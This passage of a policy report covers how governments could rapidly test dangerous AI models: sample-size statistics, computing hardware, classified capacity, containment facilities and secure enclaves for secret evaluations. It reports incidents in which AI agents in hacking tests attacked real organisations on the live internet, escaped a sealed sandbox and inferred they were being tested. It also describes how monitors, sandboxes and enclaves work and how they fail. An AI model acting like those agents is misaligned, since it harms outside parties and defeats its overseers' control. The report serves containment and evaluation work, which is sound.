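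A textbook approximation shows why a fixed number of attempts is wasteful. If attempts are independent and the true success rate is *p*, the number needed for a 97% range of width *w* is:

attempts ≈ (4.34 ÷ w)² × p × (1 − p)

Getting a range 5 points wide takes about 1,900 attempts for a model that succeeds half the time and about 360 for one that succeeds 95% of the time. The calculation in optstop allows for tasks of unequal difficulty, but it too saved the most when models did very well or very badly.

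Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tried stopping early on tests of about 200 questions or writing tasks with 10 attempts at each. This would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts across nine settings, with an average of 81%. Scores differed from the full-test scores by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. With pass/fail scoring, which is used for capture-the-flag tasks, the saving was 59% to 84%.

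Even the lowest of those pass/fail savings would cut the $1 million bill above to about $410,000. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because the example has only half as many tasks and Pilditch expects smaller tests to save less. Pilditch's main experiment also left out long agent tasks, which account for most of the cost.

Stopping early is most dangerous when success is rare. If a model can carry out an attack once in 20 attempts, ten attempts will miss it 60% of the time, and fewer will miss it more often. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the range as five times wider than it is, so it keeps testing. The nine settings did not test this safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but Pilditch checked it separately. For the most dangerous tasks, a team could make every planned attempt and let optstop report what it would have saved. The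 team can use the savings from easier tasks to raise the caps on hard ones.

### Running the model on one's own processors

With an open-weight or stolen model, the team first needs enough memory to hold the weights:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with one trillion parameters, or individual weights, takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each is stored in one byte. A high-end AI processor with 141 gigabytes of memory holds just under a seventh of that, so the team needs eight, the number in a standard AI server. The eight have 1,128 gigabytes in total, which leaves 128 for the model's working memory. Each attempt in progress uses some of that memory, which limits how many can run at once.

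One trillion parameters is a realistic size. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, which would need five such processors at one byte per parameter. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with about one trillion. A government that had sized its equipment for DeepSeek-V3 would have had too little memory for Kimi K2 seven months later. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of a later model in the same series, Kimi K3, in July 2026.

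The memory a model needs depends as much on the bytes per parameter as on the number of parameters. The table shows the smallest number of processors that could hold a trillion-parameter model, for the 141-gigabyte type and for the older and very common Nvidia H100, which has 80 gigabytes.

| Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | 141-gigabyte processors | 80-gigabyte processors |
|---|---|---|---|
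| Half | 500 gigabytes | 4 | 7 |
| One | 1,000 gigabytes | 8 | 13 |
| Two | 2,000 gigabytes | 15 | 25 |

A team short of processors can store each parameter less precisely, but this may make the model slightly worse and lead testers to underrate it. Fine-tuning the model as part of elicitation takes several times as much memory as running it.

Enough hardware to hold the model is only the minimum. Suppose one eight-processor server handles 20,000 tokens a second in total across all attempts. It would finish the 10-billion-token test in about six days, but the 100-billion-token version would take 58. Ten servers would finish the larger test in about six days, because separate attempts can run on separate machines. At an illustrative rent of $3 per processor per hour, the smaller test would cost about $3,300, far less than the $100,000 a developer would charge. Someone has to set up the servers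 first, and the Engineering Playbook's advice on hosting is meant to shorten that work.

### Public machines that evaluators can use

In Britain the obvious place to run a large open-weight model is Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol and the largest machine in the AI Research Resource, the government's pool of computing for researchers. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so a trillion-byte model would need about a dozen chips, or 0.2% of the machine. Researchers normally apply for a fixed allocation of time. AISI already has priority access to national computing, so a surge team working under it could probably start without an application, but a team in another ministry would need its own arrangement.

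MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, operates a smaller machine in Virginia, the Federal AI Sandbox, where agencies can train and evaluate models. Its 248 H100 processors could run 15 copies of a trillion-byte model at 16 processors each. If each copy also handled 20,000 tokens a second, a team using the whole machine could finish the 100-billion-token test in about four days. Agencies also use the machine for weather modelling, aviation and other work, so a surge team would need an agreement in advance about whose jobs take priority.

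The US national laboratories have far larger machines. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief from the America First Policy Institute, described Solstice, a machine the Department of Energy was building with Nvidia and Oracle. It was planned to have the capacity of 100,000 H100s and to start running in 2026. An evaluation would need a tiny share of that. But supercomputers generally run scientific jobs from a queue, and their staff have to approve outside users and unfamiliar software. Agreeing in advance on a small reserved share, and practising with it once or twice a year, would be a light burden on a laboratory.

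### The shortage of classified computing

Some tests can't run on any of these machines because the questions, the results or the model's uses are secret. In the United States, an important part of the government's testing now needs classified computers for this reason. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury and two security agencies to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models.

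Mahmood wrote in March 2026 that high-security AI computing "barely exists today". In 2025 US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 H100 processors for classified work. Its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much computing power on classified networks. Those 28 processors could run one copy of a trillion-byte model. At the speed assumed above, the 100-billion-token test would take them 58 days.

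The shortage has already made it harder for the CIA, the National Security Agency and others to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. Those versions need Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require special liquid cooling and a lot of electricity. Anthropic's Mythos ran better on the new chips but could also run on the previous generation. So a government can have an agreement with a developer, staff with clearances and a finished test, and still be unable to run the model on its classified network.

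Money will not fix this quickly. The White House approved a secret $9 billion request, which Congress had not yet passed when the report appeared in May 2026, and moved $800 million from other uses to get some computing sooner. The Philadelphia Inquirer says the agencies would face a significant delay even with immediate funding, because classified data centres are physically separate from commercial ones and companies cannot quickly convert one into the other. Mahmood's proposal for a new secure facility, also with the capacity of 100,000 H100s, sets an ambitious schedule of 18 months.

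Companies have begun to offer more computing. On 30 June 2026, Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* that Amazon's cloud business was offering US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits. A month later, according to The Next Web's *The AI cloud is heading into the vault* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos planned to run AI processors inside facilities accredited for secret intelligence. The Next Web describes the constraint as "not chips but clearance", which seems to contradict reports of a chip shortage. Both can be true if the shortage is of chips inside accredited buildings, since CoreWeave has plenty of processors elsewhere.

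Evaluators need much less of this capacity than the agencies that want AI for daily intelligence work. At the speeds assumed here, 160 H100s in a classified facility could run ten copies of a trillion-byte model and finish even the 100-billion-token test in about six days. But evaluators would compete for those processors with people who use them every day, so a government would have to decide in advance whose work takes priority.

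## What makes a testing facility safe enough for a dangerous model?

Governments design classified data centres to keep spies out, but a facility for testing dangerous models must also confine the model, which evaluators call containment. An agent in a hacking test may have a command line, no safeguards and an instruction to break into something, so the facility has to restrict it to the targets that the testers chose.

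What spies would want to steal from an evaluation team depends on how the team gets the model. A team that holds a developer's private weights attracts the same well-funded thieves as the developer. Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring of 2026, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A small government team can't match that, so it should probably leave the weights with the developer whenever it can.

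With API access there is less to steal, but a thief who took the team's key could use a model without safeguards until somebody cancelled the key. The tests and transcripts are also worth stealing. A developer could train its next model on leaked questions, and anyone who read a transcript of a successful attack could learn how to repeat it.

An agent can also leak secrets. In an AI Security Institute experiment published in April 2026, an agent used its surroundings and its knowledge of the institute's work to infer that it was in a test sandbox. An agent with outside connections could include such information in its requests to other services, either through its own reasoning or because someone had planted text to steer it.

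Most controls help against both escaping agents and thieves, since a blocked connection also keeps a thief from sending out stolen files. Logging is an exception because testers need full records to find out what an agent did, but those records contain dangerous material that somebody has to guard.

### The parts of a facility

The innermost part is the sandbox, where the agent's commands run. The Docker container in the earlier example shares the core of the host machine's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let the agent escape. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own operating system and is harder to escape. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* provides free sandboxes, so a team can have one working within days.

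Making a sandbox strong enough to hold a skilled hacker takes longer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed sandbox during an evaluation through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic now asks outside testers to have the model look for ways out under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, before the real test begins.

The sandbox's connections also need limits. By default, Anthropic allows no internet access in hacking tests. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and testers should confirm this before every evaluation. OpenAI has gone further with its own research machines. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls that should keep a single breached component from opening a way to the internet.

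Some of the mistakes these checks would catch are mundane. Irregular, the company that worked with AISI on token budgets, ran tests for several developers in an environment that accidentally had internet access. The invented name of the target company matched a real web address, and a few models targeted the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* recommends rechecking such names before every run, because people constantly register new addresses.

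If the model runs on the developer's machines, the connection to its API is the only one the team can't close. The team should route it through a gateway, a single server that holds the API keys, forwards each request and keeps a copy. The keys never enter the sandbox, so an agent can't take them, and the team can stop every run at once by shutting down the gateway. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends credentials that expire quickly and that operators can revoke at any time. A team running an open-weight model inside the facility can do without outside connections.

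Live monitoring is harder to get right because ordinary security software looks for signs of an attack, and a hacking test consists almost entirely of attacks. The monitor has to distinguish attacks on the practice target from attacks on anything else, so it needs the scope of each test. Irregular found unauthorised actions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

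When runs rarely go wrong, most alarms are false. Suppose a team makes 10,000 runs, one of which goes wrong, and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The team will get about 100 false alarms and at most one real one. Checking them at half an hour each takes about 50 hours. Irregular says that clients typically want results in 48 to 72 hours, so somebody would have to check alarms day and night for most of the test.

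Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system needs roughly 20% as much as the models it monitors. If the monitor shared the server, it would add about a day to the six-day, single-server test described earlier.

Someone must also have the authority to stop a test. Under OpenAI's rule, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule is useful because it makes pausing the default when the teams are unsure. A surge team drawn from several agencies and companies could easily spend the half hour arguing about whose decision it is, so it needs a named person on duty who can stop a run without asking anyone. *Securing AI testing environments* also advises testing the emergency shutdown.

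The table separates what a team with no facility could probably arrange in days from what would take weeks or months. The division is a rough estimate.

| Part | Within days | Weeks or months |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machines | Rented virtual machines with free sandbox software | Hardening them and trying to break out |
| Network limits | A block on all outside connections | Controls that let some traffic through so that tests stay realistic |
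| Gateway | One shared connection with basic logs | Security review, and keys that expire automatically |
| Live monitoring | An alarm for any unexpected connection | A monitor that recognises attacks outside the test's scope |
| Staff | People whom another agency has already cleared | New clearances, which can take more than a year |
| Stop rules | A written rule and a rota | Rehearsals with everyone who would take part |
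| Premises | A locked room with its own network | A building accredited for secret work |

### AISI's incident of July 2026

AISI had a strong sandbox but weak network limits when it began a routine hacking test on 25 July 2026. The test compared an existing simulated network with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that each agent worked on a virtual machine separated from the institute's other systems. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do for a capable attacker, who would have internet access and might get round the filters.

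In 10 of the 122 runs, agents acted outside the test on the live internet, against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and knew of no resulting harm. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 by Anthropic's Mythos 5, about one in five, and the tenth was among the 35 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These numbers are small, and most of the actions were part of one line of activity. AISI said it couldn't yet tell how likely such behaviour was under other conditions.

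The agents already had a permitted way out, so they did not break out of the virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. A stronger sandbox alone would not have prevented this incident.

AISI found out on the morning of Tuesday 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes, and within an hour they had ended all the runs, isolated the machines and shut off internal access to the most capable models. But the activity had begun up to three days earlier, and there was no live monitoring of the evaluation itself. The test had started on a Saturday. Nobody has said that this mattered, but long agent runs do continue through nights and weekends.

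The design of the test contributed too. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules, but in others it had what it needed and still broke them. The prompt named the networks to attack and several systems to leave alone, but gave no rules for using the internet (OpenAI, 2026). AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

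AISI told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, six days after the alert. Other testers may have been running the same model under similar conditions during those six days, so a government would do well to agree a deadline for such warnings in advance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, including coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and checking containment before any agent resumes work.

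### The changes AISI made

On 4 August AISI published its account and promised three changes. It would control internet access in detail in its hacking tests, as it already did in all its other evaluations, and require staff to justify each grant of access. It would build monitoring that could block out-of-scope actions in real time. And it would design tests on the assumption that a capable model may exceed its instructions, with extra checks that each task can be solved in the intended way. AISI also began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, and planned an independent review by METR.

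AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests while several of its teams did the work, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its evaluation activity. It called this a first phase, so some tests were still on hold and security work continued. Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by early December OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. AISI's hacking tests were evidently running again at full difficulty.

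The companies needed weeks as well. Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models after the July incidents and had resumed them by 31 August. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed its research workloads one by one. On 18 August, a significant number of workloads involving Astra were still on hold.

### Why containment has to exist before the team arrives

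About nine weeks passed between the alert at AISI and its October announcement, even though AISI is the best-funded body of its kind and was improving a facility it already had. A new team starting from nothing would be unlikely to finish much sooner unless it accepted more risk or ran fewer kinds of test.

In the calculation at the start, a government with its software, computing and access ready got its first result on day 15. Suppose it also had to build its containment, and that this took 65 days, starting while the experts were assembling. Testing would then begin on day 65 and give its first result 10 days later, on day 75. Leaving containment out of the plan would therefore delay the first result more than leaving out any of the other preparations.

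The most informative tests need the most permissive conditions. Internet access lets an agent look things up and fetch tools as a real attacker would, but it also means a mistake can harm people outside the facility. Without that access, the team may underestimate the model. A team in a hurry could be tempted to run the tests in a facility that isn't safe enough and rely on watching them closely, even though nobody understands the model yet.

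AISI had opened internet access mainly so that agents could download tools. A local store of common hacking tools would meet much of that need, and a set of simulated websites would meet a little more. Irregular, which has a commercial interest in selling realistic tests, still considers controlled internet access essential for some scenarios because attackers rely on it. A surge team could sensibly start with question lists, which involve no tools, and then test agents in a sealed sandbox. It would open connections only if the sealed tests left an important doubt and live monitoring was already working.

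Written instructions to the model help a little. Anthropic advises testers to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access. A model that has been told it is offline, and then finds a connection, may conclude that the websites it sees are part of the exercise. Such instructions are easy to add, but *Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone.

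Preparation may also determine whether the team gets a model with reduced safeguards. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to Anthropic's practices on isolation, checks before each run and live monitoring. A government team that can't follow these practices may only get the version with safeguards.

No independent regulator inspects the environment in which models are tested, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic has resumed the tests in which its models attacked real companies*. Evaluators work under contracts with the companies they assess. A government could ask its cyber defence agency to inspect its testing facility once a year, which would also show, before an emergency, whether the rules for stopping a test work.

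### What classified testing adds and what it costs

Some governments will want to run the most sensitive tests on classified systems. The AI Security Institute argued in 2024 that state evaluators can use national security information in their tests, which a private company usually cannot. Suppose an intelligence agency knows which step a foreign weapons programme failed at. It can test whether a model supplies that step, but anyone who saw the question would learn what the agency knows, so both the question and the result have to stay secret. The US executive order of June 2026 requires a classified benchmark for hacking, and by early August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking ability, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

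A classified network usually has no connection to the public internet, so an agent inside it could not have done what the agents did in AISI's test. But unless the testers separate their machines from the rest of the network, an agent that goes out of bounds could reach classified information.

Few people can work in a classified facility, because security clearances take a long time and many specialists can't get one. The developer's own engineers, who know best how to get the model to perform well, may not have clearances either. Without enough experts to elicit the model's abilities, a classified test may well produce a lower score than an open one. Officials could then wrongly conclude from the low score that the model isn't dangerous.

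Software also reaches classified networks slowly, because somebody has to check each new version before transferring it. A classified copy of Inspect will often be months behind, and a new model may not work with it on the first day. The same staff would have to bring in the tools, sandbox images and security fixes. One person could do most of this in quiet months, but few people could do it quickly during a crisis.

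The most serious drawback of secret testing may be that outsiders cannot check the results. METR has had to repair faulty tasks and correct its own statistics. Secret tests will contain similar errors, but far fewer people will be able to notice them. A developer told that its model failed can't check whether the task was broken, and the public can't judge a minister's statement that a model is safe. A government can reduce the problem by having a second cleared team, perhaps from an ally, repeat the main tests, and by running every secret test on older models whose abilities are already well known.

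It makes sense to keep most of the work unclassified and reserve the classified system for the few tasks that need it. But officials may classify the results of an unclassified test. If an outside chemist shows that a model can solve a serious weapons problem, for example, the chemist may lose access to the transcript before the analysis is finished. The government should decide beforehand which kinds of results it would classify, who would take over the analysis, and how the chemist could keep helping.

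## Can a secret test be run on a secret model?

Keeping a test secret means hiding the questions from the model's developer as well as from the outsiders a classified network keeps out. If testers send their questions through an API, the questions reach the developer's machines as readable text. If they run the model themselves, the developer has to hand over the model's weights, its most valuable property. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a frontier model's weights in order to keep a test secret.

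Negotiating the terms of access can take longer than the test. Beers and Toner (2025) observed in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that outside researchers typically have to sign lengthy legal agreements, work in a secure building or accept strict limits on what they may ask. Open-weight models avoid the problem because testers can run them on their own machines, so the questions never leave those machines.

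For a private model, the two sides can instead run the test on a machine that neither of them can look into.

### How the hardware keeps a secret

Computers routinely encrypt stored files and network traffic, but to calculate with data, a processor normally needs it in readable form in memory, where whoever controls the machine can copy it. A secure enclave is a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave puts in memory, so an owner who copies the memory gets scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.

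The testers need more than secrecy, because the owner could run a different program and send back invented results. Attestation guards against this with signed proof from the hardware of exactly which software an enclave is running.

The proof starts in the factory, where the chipmaker burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the chipmaker publishes a certificate with which anyone can check the chip's signatures. As the enclave loads its software, the hardware calculates a hash of each layer, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. In simplified form, with H as the hash function:

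F₁ = H(firmware)
F₂ = H(F₁, operating system)
F₃ = H(F₂, test program)

Tampering with the firmware changes F₁, and therefore F₂ and F₃, so a tester needs to check only the last fingerprint. The chip signs that fingerprint together with a random number the tester has just sent, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. The signed report also contains the enclave's temporary public key, so the tester can open an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave.

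The tester has to know what F₃ should be. If the source code is public and always compiles to an identical file, anyone can build the software and calculate its fingerprint. Engineers call this a reproducible build. Without one, the tester learns that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not which.

An enclave reduces the need for trust without removing it. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud provider and the chipmaker would have to collude to defeat its protections. The chipmaker keeps its lowest-level firmware secret, so users have to trust that part. All users get the same firmware, which makes it hard to target any one of them.

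A valid attestation doesn't make a program harmless. This is a toy version of a program that a government and a developer might run together:

```python
def joint_test(model, questions, answers):
    right = 0
    for question, answer in zip(questions, answers):
        if model(question) == answer:
            right += 1
    return right / len(questions)
```

The developer supplies `model`, the government supplies the questions and answers, and the program returns only one number. If somebody changed the last line to `return questions`, the program would give away the whole test, and the chip would still produce a valid signature. Attestation proves which program is running, but people have to read the program to find out what it does.

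### A joint evaluation, step by step

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, built a free package called PySyft to manage such tests. Suppose a government wants to put secret chemistry questions to a company's unreleased model.

Each side first shares a mock version of what it is protecting. The company provides a fake model that uses the same text input and output format as the real one, and the government provides invented questions in its usual format. A government programmer can then write and debug the test program without access to the real model.

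The programmer submits the program with rules on which data it may use, when it may run and who may receive the output. Staff on both sides read the program and the rules, then approve or reject them.

The company may not want to reveal the code that runs its model, and the government may not want to reveal the code that marks answers. Either side can black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions on an approved list. These functions do elementary work, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of them can send data out of the enclave. The other side can then approve the code without reading all of it, because the hidden parts cannot leak the questions or the weights.

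One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine. The only extra power this gives the host is to switch the enclave off. Both sides request an attestation and compare its fingerprint with that of the software they expect. If the fingerprints match, the company sends its weights and the government sends its questions, each over an encrypted connection.

The enclave runs the program only if both sides have approved it, and releases the result to the parties listed in the rules, which may be only the government. Then it shuts down and deletes what it held. Anything left on the machine is unreadable because the temporary key is gone.

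### The 2024 trial

In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI rehearsed these steps with a public model and public data in place of secret ones. Anthropic contributed GPT-2, a model from 2019, and AISI contributed five rows of CAMEL-bio, a biology dataset. They used an Nvidia H100 in Microsoft's cloud, with everyone on one call. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that agreeing on the computation and carrying it out took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the model and data, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that.

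Human work therefore took up about 96% of the time. Each side had to read the program and its rules, check the enclave's software from the start-up code to the application, and sign off. The participants faced a lot of technical detail, and some wanted something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser. They could not automate the decision, because each side was judging whether an unfamiliar program might expose something it wanted to protect.

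The 28 minutes did not include setting up servers on each side or changing firewall rules, and the lawyers presumably had little to negotiate because nothing was secret. But approval time should depend on the length of the program and hardly at all on the number of questions, so a test with 5,000 questions might need no more review than one with five. At 10 gigabits a second, for example, a trillion-byte model would take about 13 minutes to send, and the transfer could run unattended.

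The trial kept less secret than a real test would need to. Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, as Beers and Toner point out, and the researcher running the test could see the model's whole design. The 2026 method of blacking out code is meant to fix both problems.

### The 2026 test of a commercial model

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test of this kind with real secrets on both sides. Two organisations separately tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched that January, used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark developed by the industry group MLCommons. These prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and they covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts,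 designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

The model ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI encrypted its prompts, and its own staff decrypted and graded the responses. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI took no payment for the work.

The test was modest, since Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July of the previous year. Trask and colleagues don't give the number of prompts or how long the test took, so a government can't use their report to plan its own test. They do confirm that legal agreements and code review were again a bigger obstacle than computing.

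They also acknowledge three gaps in the protection. Gemini's software included proprietary parts that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict to the approved list, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering for the project. Outsiders could not reproduce builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

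Google was therefore the model's owner, the cloud provider and part of the system that vouched for the enclave. The case for enclaves depends on the cloud provider having little reason to collude against its customer, but Google had an obvious interest in seeing the questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) states without qualification that Google cannot see the prompts. Nothing suggests that it tried to, but AVERI still had to rely partly on Google's good faith.

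A government whose test questions concern weapons should ask for stronger safeguards. The 2024 design would let it rent the enclave from a different cloud company and have someone else check the attestation. Eliminating the uninspected code would be harder, and probably harder still for a newer, more complicated model.

The American testing centre had begun working with OpenMined before the Gemini test. NIST's *Announcement* (2026), released on 27 March, describes a research agreement between CAISI and OpenMined on testing AI when the model, the data or the benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The two organisations will use PySyft, and NIST expects the findings to inform voluntary standards and best practices. The agreement is for research, and the announcement includes no commitment to a working service and names no developer. The agreement's main benefit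 to a surge team may be that a few government staff will already know the software.

### Larger models, agents and elicitation

At one byte per parameter, the H100 in the Gemini test could hold fewer than 80 billion parameters, while a surge team might face a model with a trillion or more. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. It reports tests of models with up to 397 billion parameters on eight newer Nvidia processors in one machine, with the protection on and then off. Together, those processors have enough memory for a trillion parameters at one byte each.

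The protection cut the models' speed by about 1% to 3% with careful settings, and by 30% to 40% with standard software and poor settings. The careful settings would add a few hours to the six-day, single-server test described earlier, while the poor ones would add two and a half to four days. A team should find the right settings before it needs them. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably gains from good results, but they also report the bad configurations. They measured only speed and did not test whether the protection holds.

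Models too big for one machine are a harder case. With the protection on, processors in different machines can't exchange data directly, so the data has to go through the main processors. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows the model. Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system may help, because it extends the protection across a rack of 72 processors. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reported in January 2026 that Nvidia's partners would begin to offer the system in the second half of the year.

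A list of questions suits an enclave because nothing has to leave until the end, but an agent keeps sending commands to other machines. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, found no established system that protects the whole chain. The model and its memory can sit inside one enclave, but tools and external services usually lie at least partly outside it. For a hacking test, the testers would have to put the simulated network in the same enclave, or in others that each need their own attestation.

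Live monitoring also gets harder. After AISI's incident in July, any team would want to watch an agent as it works, so the agreed rules would have to let a running transcript out to the testers. The developer's own monitors would see nothing unless the government let them read part of the test.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could help with containment. If a model altered its sandbox or its own weights, the fingerprint would stop matching and the enclave would halt. But the fingerprints they describe record software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator with access could change the code afterwards. The hardware would need to keep checking after loading to catch a model doing the same.

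Joint approval could also hamper elicitation. If each change to a prompt needed a joint approval as long as the one in 2024, fifty rounds would take more than 22 hours of meetings. The two sides can avoid most of this by approving one general program that accepts any prompt and returns the answers only to the testers. The prompts then count as data and don't need individual approval.

A general program doesn't solve everything. The developer's engineers can't help with failed prompts that they aren't allowed to see, and the testers can't look at the model's inner workings. An ordinary API doesn't let them do that either, but an enclave eventually might. Both sides could approve a program that examines the model's internal activity, or fine-tunes the model, and releases only the results. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight protected processors was about 10% to 13% slower with the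 recommended settings, which is bearable. The published pilots only involved sending prompts and collecting answers.

Testers may also be unsure whether they have the right model. Attestation covers the software they have agreed to, but they have no independent fingerprint of the secret weights, so a developer could load a weaker version. Beers and Toner expected later systems to detect such a switch. A developer could help by committing in writing to a fingerprint of the weights it plans to release, but someone would then have to check that the public service uses those weights.

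### Leaks through timing and flaws in the chips

An enclave hides what a model reads and writes, but not how long it takes. *PAGE404* (2026) reports a test of 20 prompts on a small Google model, whose running time grew in step with the number of tokens. The test used a shared processor without an enclave, but encrypting the memory would not by itself remove the pattern. At 50 tokens a second, a 40-token refusal takes under a second, while a 2,000-token set of instructions takes 40 seconds. A host that can see only whether the processor is busy might therefore work out how many questions the model answered rather than refused. Testers could obscure the pattern by running many questions at once.

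Some leaks reveal much more. Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, reconstructed prompts and answers almost word for word from a model inside an Intel enclave. To save time, the software in their experiment skipped the parts of the model that a given word didn't activate. By watching which areas of memory the enclave used, the researchers could tell which parts were skipped and work back to the words.

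The attack needed control of the host machine and a copy of the weights. An outsider would rarely have both, but a developer that hosts the test in its own cloud has both. The attack also relied on that shortcut and on running the model without an AI processor, so reviewers could block it by refusing to approve software that works this way.

Flaws in the chips are more worrying because no reviewer can fix them. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes TEE.fail, in which an attacker puts a small, cheap device between a memory chip and its slot and takes over the machine's operating system. The attack takes three minutes and defeats the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. It works because these chips encrypt the same data at the same address identically every time, so an eavesdropper can spot repetitions and eventually recover secret keys. An attacker who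 steals an attestation key can forge the proof that the whole arrangement depends on.

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix, and according to *TEE Anchor* (2026) a full repair needs new hardware. An attacker needs physical access to the machine, so a guarded data centre offers better protection. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret from one generation of AMD server processors. Testers who know about the flaw can refuse attestations from that generation.

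Nvidia's protection has these problems too, because it relies on the Intel and AMD enclaves around it. It is also proprietary, complicated and hard for outsiders to inspect, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025).

In a test between two wary parties, the host is best placed to exploit such flaws, so a developer would not want its weights in a government building and a government would not want its questions in the developer's. A guarded data centre that belongs to neither side looks like the best compromise. The most secret intelligence probably shouldn't go into an enclave on a commercial machine.

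### Enclave, locked room or contract

A government can also send its testers to a locked room on the developer's premises, or use the ordinary API under a contract that forbids the developer from logging the questions. The table compares these options with using an enclave and with handing over the weights.

| Arrangement | Could the developer learn the questions? | Could the testers take the weights? | Main source of delay |
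|---|---|---|---|
| API with a no-logging contract | Yes, if it breaks its promise or makes a mistake | No | Negotiating the contract |
| Locked room at the developer's premises | Yes, unless the testers control the machine | Only by getting a copy past the guards | Travel, premises and rules on what may leave |
| Secure enclave | Only through a hardware flaw, a side channel or hidden code | Only through a hardware flaw, a side channel or hidden code | Legal agreements and code review |
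| Weights handed to the government | No | Yes | Persuading the developer |

A locked room is useful when people need to read a lot of sensitive material and ask questions about it. In the summer of 2026, three METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises after its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They pieced together what the agents had done from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research. An enclave would have suited this work poorly because they had no fixed list of questions. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so even visitors on site may not see everything.

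A no-logging contract is the quickest choice and may be good enough for most tests. Isaac and colleagues, who have reason to favour the new method, acknowledge that such contracts have long kept test prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues answer that prompts could still leak by accident, and cite a study that found signs of contamination in about half of 31 models. That study looked at public mathematics benchmarks, so it is weak evidence that developers break promises about private ones. The better argument for an enclave is that a tester would find it very hard to detect a broken promise.

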